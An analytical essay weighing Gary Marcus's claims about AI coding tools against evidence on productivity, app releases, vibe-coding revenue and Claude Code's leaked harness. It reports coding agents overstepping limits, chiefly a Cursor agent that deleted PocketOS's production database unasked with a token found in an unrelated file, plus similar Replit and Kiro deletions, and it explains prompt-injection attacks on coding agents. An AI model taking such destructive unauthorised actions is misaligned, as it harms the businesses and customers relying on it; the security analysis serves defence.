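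Epoch AI, a research group, measured output in hours of work rather than lines of code. It asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced developer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex repository. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours of such work on a small but growing share of days. The results depend on how accurate the models' estimates are.

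### Have the tracks appeared?

Marcus had argued in 2024 that a tenfold gain in productivity would leave visible evidence. In September 2025 the software developer Mike Judge looked for it. Judge (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, asked why, if AI had made so many developers so productive, there was no flood of shovelware, which is cheap software produced in bulk. His charts of new software releases were flat, and he concluded that "Nobody is shipping more than before."

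Judge believed that AI made him about 25% faster until he read the METR study. He then timed his own work and found that he was a median of 21% slower with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that AI slowed him down, but he reasoned that a doubling of his speed would have been obvious. In *Is vibe coding dying?*, Marcus cited Judge's essay as a scathing comparison of the promise of vibe coding with the reality. Judge's charts covered releases by everyone, so they were more relevant to the tenfold claim than to amateurs.

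Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, quickly objected that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools had become good enough to matter. Later data supported this objection. Santo (2026), who had found Judge's question compelling when it came out, reported in *The shovelware cometh* that the number of "Show HN" posts, in which people present their own projects on Hacker News, had more than doubled in the year to February 2026.

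App stores provide a better test. Demirer and colleagues found that between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, rising to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. On Google's Android store, new apps fell for a long time to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

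More software is now being released, so Judge's claim that nobody was shipping more is out of date. The increase is still much too small for a tenfold gain in productivity. Even on the iPhone, where growth was clearest, the number of new apps roughly doubled or tripled, and some of those apps may have been made to meet demand for AI products, not because programming became easier.

Few people are using the additional apps. In the three stores with usage data, the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find and try them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Their figures also leave out companies' internal software and personal tools that nobody publishes, so a tool like Roose's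 lunch planner could work well without being counted.

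## Vibe-coding failures, insecure agents and a deleted database

AI coding tools can produce unsafe software, and an agent can harm a company's systems while writing it. Counts of new apps and pull requests don't measure these risks. Marcus wrote about them in August 2025 and again in April 2026, after an agent deleted a company's database. Between those posts, he suggested that the public was giving up on vibe coding.

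### Prompt injection, August 2025

Marcus went to Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2025 and came away alarmed. He then wrote an essay, *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, with Nathan Hamiel, a research director at Kudelski Security. They argued that coding agents give attackers many new ways into a computer system.

They were mainly concerned with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an LLM reads, so that the LLM acts for the attacker. An LLM receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of any files or web pages as one continuous text. Training teaches it to give some parts more weight, but nothing forces it to treat a file or web page only as information, so a sentence in a downloaded file can work as a command.

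An attack on a chatbot may cause nothing worse than embarrassment. In one early case, a software developer got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevy Tahoe for a dollar. But a coding agent runs commands, often with the programmer's access rights, so a successful attack may give the attacker control of the machine. The agent also routinely reads text written by strangers, because programmers constantly reuse other people's code and documentation.

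At the conference, Nvidia researchers Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang demonstrated several attacks of this kind. They advised programmers to turn off the mode in Cursor that lets its agent run commands without asking. Marcus and Hamiel thought asking for approval was only a partial defense, since a programmer in a hurry may accept a change the way people accept terms of service.

Hamiel and a colleague, Nils Amiet, had found a different weakness in CodeRabbit, a popular AI tool that reviews code. They got their own code to run on the company's servers, where they found a private key that would have let them read and change more than a million repositories. They reported the problem and CodeRabbit fixed it. Qodo, another company they warned, also fixed its product, but some vendors never replied.

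The CodeRabbit finding is better evidence about permissions than about LLMs. Hamiel and Amiet got in through an ordinary program that CodeRabbit ran during its reviews, and they didn't need to trick the language model. A review service without AI would have been just as exposed if it had run the same program with access to the same key. AI adds to the danger mainly because developers are giving more tools this kind of access.

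Hamiel advises developers to "refrain, restrict, trap". They should refrain from using LLMs where a failure would be dangerous, restrict what the system can read and run, and trap its inputs and outputs by checking them for attacks and leaked secrets. Restriction is probably the most dependable because it still works when an attack on the model succeeds. An agent can't leak a password it has no access to, whereas a filter has to recognize each new attack.

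AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. That could work well against ordinary mistakes like CodeRabbit's. It would do less against prompt injection, which comes from the way LLMs process text, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct.

Marcus and Hamiel wrote that the best defense would be to avoid coding agents altogether, though they doubted that many developers would give up tools that save "massive amounts of time". The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they happen or how much damage they do, so they don't settle whether avoiding agents would be worth the lost time. They also wrote that anyone who writes code with an LLM is "asking for trouble", without citing any measurement of how secure such code is. The experiment Marcus cited in 2024 mostly tested students using a model from 2022.

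### The falling-usage chart, October 2025

Marcus returned to the subject of amateur coders in October 2025 with *Is vibe coding dying?* The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, usually an enthusiast, had just posted a chart in which the use of vibe-coding tools rose steeply and then fell for months. Marcus thought that the tools were fine for demos but not for complex apps, that their code would be hard to maintain, and that customers were "finally figuring that out". He attributed these limits to LLMs' difficulty with problems unlike those in their training data, but accepted that vibe coding could work well for something very familiar.

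He also told readers that he had said in October 2024 and March 2025 that vibe coding by amateurs would "never be remotely reliable". That is stronger than what he had written. The 2024 post was mainly about programmers' productivity, and his reply to Roose made an exception for very narrow cases.

dev.ua's *Is the Vibe coding hype over?* cites figures from the bank Barclays showing a drop in traffic to several products that turn written descriptions into working apps. Traffic had fallen by 40% at Lovable, by 27% at Bolt.new and by 64% since May at Vercel's v0, while Replit had slipped only slightly. But people may stop visiting a site for many reasons, including that they were only curious. Lovable's founder, Anton Osika, responded with internal data showing that the number of paying users was still growing, according to the newsletter Agent Pulse. Analysts quoted in Briefly's *AI vibe coding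 tools were supposed to change everything* doubted that the growth would last, because many customers paid by the month and could leave at any time.

The market grew instead. Lovable had annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions projected over a year) of $100 million in June 2025. A year later it had $500 million, Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable*. By September 2026 it had reached $600 million, chief technology officer Fabian Hedin said in an interview covered by Constantin (2026) in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*. Replit was making about $240 million a year in late 2025, up from $2.8 million the year before, according to Briefly's *Vibe coding startup Replit is projecting $1 billion in revenue*. In early 2026 Replit said it was on track for $1 billion by the end of the year, Mitra (2026) noted in *Replit's Next Billion-Dollar Opportunity*.

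These are all the companies' own figures, and growth may now be slowing. In November 2026 Lovable's head of growth still put its revenue at "over $600 million". *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026) also reported 1.2 million new projects a week. Even so, vibe coding was not dying in the fall of 2025. Later the same day, in *Five signs that Generative AI is losing traction*, Marcus criticized investors who assume that a rising line on a graph will keep rising. He came close to making the same mistake about a falling line in his own post, although he phrased its title as a question.

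But revenue doesn't show that the apps work well. By August 2026, people had created more than 60 million projects on Lovable, and the apps drew more than 900 million visits a month (Reuters, *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation*, 2026). That averages about 15 monthly visits per project, so most probably have very few users. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) described tools that felt good to build but failed or went unused.

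Hedin said that Deutsche Telekom had built more than 2,000 apps for important uses, which suggests that vibe coding is good for more than demos. He also said that large companies had found their staff had made thousands of apps and had asked Lovable what to do about them. Their security teams sometimes worried about all the new code, "rightfully so" in his view. Lovable says that 80% of its users are not technical, so they are largely the people Marcus had in mind. Marcus was wrong about where demand was heading, but the problem of looking after amateur software has grown with that demand.

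### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers rely on. The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

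The agent was working on a routine task in staging, an area for testing changes, when it hit a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, though Crane said nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it used an API token, a string of characters that gives software access to a service, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane said he had not known that it could also delete production data.

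Railway's system deleted the volume after a single request, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data and its backups, so both disappeared within nine seconds. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

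When Crane asked the agent to explain what it had done, it listed the rules it had broken, and he published the list as a confession. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advised readers to be skeptical of such details. When an LLM is asked why it did something, it generates a plausible answer, which is not a record of what caused the action. The deletion request is much better documented, since Railway published the same command.

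The agent's answer is still useful because it quotes the rules. One was never to guess, but the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. Another prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the database without using git, a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion. Any sensible programmer would still have seen that its purpose applied to databases too.

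Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions that an LLM receives before the user's request, are "advisory, not enforcing". A written rule only makes some outputs less likely, so the PocketOS agent could give its owner's instructions too little weight. A permission check in the provider's software would have blocked the request whatever the agent had read and however it interpreted its rules. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness in LLMs by getting a model to give too much weight to a stranger's text.

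In *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, Marcus wrote that the most important lesson of the case was that coding agents, and most generative AI, can't reliably follow rules. He concluded that people should not trust them at all. The case is good evidence that written rules are not enough to protect a production database. But his conclusion goes too far, because engineers often use unreliable parts safely by limiting the damage those parts can do. Marcus wrote in the same post that skilled coders can use these tools with careful oversight.

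Railway replied a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Mahmoud Abdelwahab announced that the company had recovered all of the data. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway has now added the same delay to those requests. Abdelwahab added that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

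PocketOS could not have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deleting a volume this way was immediate and permanent.

The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab said Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project, but conceded that the token creation process had not made this option obvious and that the easiest path gave tokens too much access.

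### Who is to blame, and are engineers still necessary?

Marcus called blaming the user "half right". He wrote that users let agents reach important files without proper backups or monitoring, but that the industry had "created a whole generation of vibe coders" who did not know better, and that the agents did not reliably take such precautions either. His judgment is fair to Crane, who had kept a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent independent backup, but it leaves out much of Railway's share of the blame. Even if the user and the agent had made the same mistakes, a token with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse.

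PocketOS also doesn't fit neatly as an example of amateur vibe coding. It was an established software business with a separate test environment, written rules for its agent and some customers who had been with it for five years. Marcus acknowledged that Crane was not totally naive, but his main distinction was still between skilled coders and amateurs. The case suggests that people who run software for a living can make the same mistakes as amateurs.

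A similar accident had happened in July 2025, when, according to Fast Company, Replit's agent deleted a customer's database despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The records turned out to be recoverable. Replit sells to people who can't program, but its chief executive said that users still have to think like developers.

Amazon disputed the cause of another case. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud system in December 2025, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon called it user error, because an employee's permissions were broader than intended. The agent and the permissions could both have been at fault, as at PocketOS, where the agent chose a destructive step and a poorly restricted token allowed it.

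These accidents don't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted how often agents did similar work without harm. Dramatic deletions also get more attention than less visible faults, and companies may not disclose some accidents. Still, an agent that can erase a company's records in nine seconds may be too dangerous to leave unsupervised, even if it almost never does so.

Marcus used the accident to attack Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A few days earlier, Amodei had made a remark that Marcus took to mean AI could replace the people who design and maintain whole systems as well as those who write code. Marcus thought this was "vastly overhyping what autonomous AI is currently in a position to do". He cited two prominent software engineers who agreed with him, Grady Booch and Gergely Orosz. Orosz wrote that the tools are fully trustworthy only under supervision,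 in areas where the user already has experience.

Marcus's position is the stronger one for agents as they were in April 2026. One of the best available models, working alone, took a step that an engineer would have checked first, and the remedies were engineering decisions about permissions, backups and delays. AI companies acted as though they agreed. In May the columnist Christopher Mims reported in The Wall Street Journal that even at OpenAI, human engineers are responsible for AI-written code in critical systems.

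The case is much weaker evidence about the future. Later models may check more carefully before they delete anything, and better defaults can protect people who know nothing about tokens. Railway's 48-hour delay now covers every customer, so the judgment of a few engineers at one company can make up for some of the expertise its users lack. Even if every system still needs an expert in charge, a company could employ far fewer engineers if one engineer with agents can do the work of three.

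Marcus thought that maintenance might be a more serious problem than lost data. He noted that some programmers had gone back to writing code by hand because AI made it too easy to fill a project with code that was hard to maintain, such as code that stores several copies of the same data that later become inconsistent. Will Wilson of the software testing company Antithesis told Fast Company that he calls such problems "toxic waste", which developers discover when they return to fix or change the code. Wilson has a commercial interest in the problem, since companies worried about AI-written code are a growing source of his business.

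## Claude Code and the change in Marcus's position

In 2025 Marcus wrote about coding agents mainly as a security risk. In early 2026 he accepted that they had become much more capable, and in April he called Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, the biggest advance in AI since the LLM. He credited its success to the ordinary, rule-based software around the model.

### The reply to Matt Shumer, February 2026

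In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay that drew nearly 50 million views on X. Shumer wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job, and that what the AI produced was usually perfect. Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*.

Marcus's main objection was that Shumer gave no data to show that the latest systems could write whole complex apps without errors. Other users had mixed experiences. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI, found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted her app's correct recordings of English sounds, which she had permission to use, and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong. Piper's story doesn't show how often such errors happen, but Shumer was making a general claim, so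 he needed data.

Shumer had also cited METR's time-horizon benchmark, which estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person, which may be much longer than the model needs. A model that completes nearly all 10-minute tasks, half of the five-hour tasks and few of the 20-hour ones has a time horizon of five hours. Someone who gives it ten five-hour tasks should expect about five failures and has to find out which tasks failed.

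Marcus complained that Shumer didn't mention that the benchmark requires only 50% success and covers only coding. These are good reasons not to read a time horizon as a measure of reliability. The benchmark can still track progress, because METR applies the same criterion to every model. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people 16 hours, according to ClawdBytes (2026), a site that covers AI. Some forecasters worried that the model had become too capable for the test to measure. Companies have released stronger models since, so the figure is probably higher now.

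An agent that succeeds only 50% of the time can still save time if checking its work is quick. Suppose a programmer spends an hour checking an agent's attempt at a five-hour task, and does the task by hand if the attempt failed. That takes three and a half hours on average. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to five and a half, which is longer than doing the task by hand from the start.

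This calculation assumes that the programmer notices every failure, and Marcus worried more about the failures that go unnoticed. He agreed with Shumer that something had changed: "You really can let things rip more in the most recent systems." But he quoted a friend, a skilled programmer, who thought this made the systems more dangerous because users relax and trust code that only looks right.

A better tool could let more errors through. Suppose an old tool gets 20 of every 100 changes wrong, and a wary programmer catches 18 of them. A new tool gets five wrong, but the programmer has stopped checking, so five errors reach users instead of two. Whether this happens depends on how much less people check, which Marcus did not try to measure. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts did not become more common even as human review declined.

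### The leaked source code, April 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code by including a debugging file in a routine update, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak exposed the harness but not the LLM itself. The harness is the ordinary software around an LLM that feeds it context, runs its tools and checks its output.

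In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argued from this code that Claude Code was neurosymbolic, meaning that it combined neural networks with explicit rules or programs, as he had recommended for 25 years. He wrote that the code's center was a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, much of it one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He took this to mean that Anthropic did not trust an LLM to match patterns precisely and had turned to classical symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. Marcus thought investors should take note.

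His figures for print.ts match those in *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a Tech Trenches article about the leak that readers of his essay discussed at length. According to the article, the 3,167 lines are a single function within the file. The function handles many unrelated tasks, including logging in to Amazon's cloud, loading plugins, switching models and responding when a user interrupts the program. Most of this is housekeeping, and little of it resembles the pattern matching Marcus described.

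Tech Trenches presented the function as an example of bad engineering and quoted a programmer who would have split it into eight to ten modules. Marcus wrote in a footnote that the symbolic code was "a mess". The 486 branch points therefore suggest poor organization at least as much as sophistication.

The file print.ts also does not seem to be the center of the program. In *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, 0xlumos traced the main loop to another file, query.ts. In *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), bits-bytes-nn called query.ts the heart of Claude Code, and Meiyappan identified it as the core in *Why Claude Code's Agent Loop Is Over 1,400 Lines* (2026). The print.ts file probably handles Anthropic's "print" option, which runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard.

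The main loop starts when a user types a request. The harness adds information about the project and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the LLM. The LLM returns text or a tool call, for example to read a file or run a command. The harness checks whether the call is allowed, runs the tool and sends back the result. This continues until the LLM stops making tool calls or the harness reaches a limit, such as a spending cap. The LLM's output determines the next step, and ordinary code carries out and restricts those steps.

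Marcus therefore seems to have picked the wrong file, but he was right that Claude Code is not a pure LLM. The permission system would have been a better example. Before running a command, the harness breaks it into parts and compares each part with a set of rules, so it can catch a forbidden deletion in the middle of a long, otherwise harmless command. Unlike the written rules in the PocketOS case, these checks run regardless of what the LLM does, although users can bypass them by choosing a mode that approves everything.

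### Is a harness neurosymbolic AI?

Marcus has long used the word "neurosymbolic" broadly. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he applied it to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. In the Claude Code essay, he applied it to Code Interpreter, a tool that lets an LLM write and run programs. Claude Code is clearly neurosymbolic by that standard.

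Marcus had hoped for much more than a model with access to ordinary programs. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he treated a neurosymbolic system as a starting point, to which researchers would have to add knowledge, reasoning and world models (internal representations of how things are and how they change). He wrote in April 2026 that only the first part of this plan had happened.

The day after the Claude Code essay, Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* described a system closer to his original idea. Researchers at Tufts University had tested robot-control models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack piece by piece without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. In their hybrid, a neural network recognizes the objects and a symbolic planner works out the moves. It solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34%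 for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version it had not seen in training, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models failed completely.

The experiment is good evidence that a symbolic planner can help with a puzzle that has exact rules, but it provides little evidence about Claude Code, where the LLM does the planning. Marcus acknowledged that the Tufts system was built for one purpose and that he would want something more general.

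Several readers objected that his definition of neurosymbolic AI was too broad to mean much. One argued that ChatGPT would have counted as neurosymbolic from the beginning, because ordinary code checks users' passwords. That example is a little unfair, since a password check plays no part in solving the user's problem, whereas a failed test can change what a coding agent's LLM writes next.

The objection is stronger against Marcus's claim about causes. The Cursor agent that developers used in METR's 2025 trial also ran its tools with ordinary code. If that agent and Claude Code are both neurosymbolic, being neurosymbolic can't explain why agents had become so much better by 2026.

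Marcus replied to his readers that he had called Claude Code an important step, with many more to go. In a post on X on 12 May, Marcus (2026) also cited its "53 symbolic tools, 500,000 lines of symbolic code" as proof that its success was not a victory for pure LLMs. He could fairly say that he had wanted hybrid systems all along. According to traeai's *Gary Marcus on Deep Learning*, an AI-written summary, he pointed to statements from 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would need supplements.

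However, the number of lines is poor evidence of what the symbolic code contributes. 0xlumos found more than 5,000 lines for a single part of the screen display, as well as a hidden feature that generates virtual pets with different hats.

### Harness or model?

A comparison of small and large harnesses gives a better idea of how much all this code matters. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven systems. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about 100 lines, with a simple loop and one tool for running commands. Its developers reported a score of at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents resolve real issues from GitHub projects. The reported scores for three much larger systems were similar:

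| Harness | Reported score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | 77.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 74% or more |
| Claude Code | 72.7% |
| Codex | 69.1% |

These scores can't be used to rank the harnesses, because the developers used different models at different times. But they show that an agent can score well on this test with very little code around the model. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in the large systems serves other purposes, such as safety, convenience and letting users add features. That code may be very valuable to a company that wants to protect its database, but it doesn't explain why an agent is good at programming.

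Other evidence supports Marcus. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who built a system that improves a harness automatically. It started with only a command line and reached 71.9% on the same test. When the researchers examined the components separately, they found that the gains came from tools, memory and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools), not from changes to the written instructions alone. The improved harness also worked with other families of models, so it had not merely adapted to one.

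The timing of the improvement suggests that the model also mattered a great deal. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dated the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. After almost four decades of programming, he stopped writing code by hand late that year. He credited the new model together with the Claude Code harness, but the harness was already in use and had been included in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. Willison, whom Fowler quoted, likewise thought that models had improved gradually until they could suddenly solve many harder problems.

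This is testimony from experienced programmers, and Anthropic was changing the harness during the same period, so we can't tell from it exactly how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness. Measuring that would require running old and new models in both old and new harnesses on the same tasks. Even if the model had a large effect, that would not prove that scaling was responsible, because companies also improve models by changing how they train them.

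Marcus offered no such comparison, so his claim that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, and not because of scaling, goes well beyond his evidence. More likely, better models made the harness more useful, and the harness let those models do more.

### What changed in his view

In February, weeks before the leak, Marcus told Shumer's readers that recent systems needed less supervision, so the dates don't support some critics' accusation that he praised Claude Code only once he had found a way to call it neurosymbolic. When a reader asked him in early 2026 to stop describing coding as a practical use of LLMs, he replied that it would be "intellectually dishonest" to say the tools had no value for coders, especially given reports about the latest Claude Code. The leak gave him an explanation for the improvement and made him much more enthusiastic about it.

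Marcus still doubted Claude Code's reliability. In the April essay he wrote that it "ain't perfect, or even close". The next day he called version 4.6 "genuinely impressive", but said it "still makes plenty of mistakes, and still can't be trusted". He quoted a friend who advised treating it as a tool rather than a complete solution. That resembles his 2024 advice to use generative AI to type faster, although an agent that can sometimes finish a whole task from a description does far more than speed up typing.

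Marcus also argued in an article for *Fortune* that AI would not take people's jobs anytime soon, according to Futurism.

In May, METR's 16-hour result for Claude Mythos Preview prompted him to write "Misplaced panic over AI progress". According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, another AI-written summary, he argued that a 50% success rate was a low bar and that short software tasks did not represent human abilities in general. He had made the same point about reliability in February, and it still held. But 16 hours is two working days, so the tasks were no longer especially short. He also suggested that some of the progress might have come from symbolic tools rather than from scaling alone, which is easier to defend than his flat claim in April.

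On 27 May, Marcus (2026) answered someone who had asked why he considered AI companies' use of harnesses a failure. He said he didn't, and called the trend "absolute vindication" of his view that neurosymbolic tools "have to be part of the solution".
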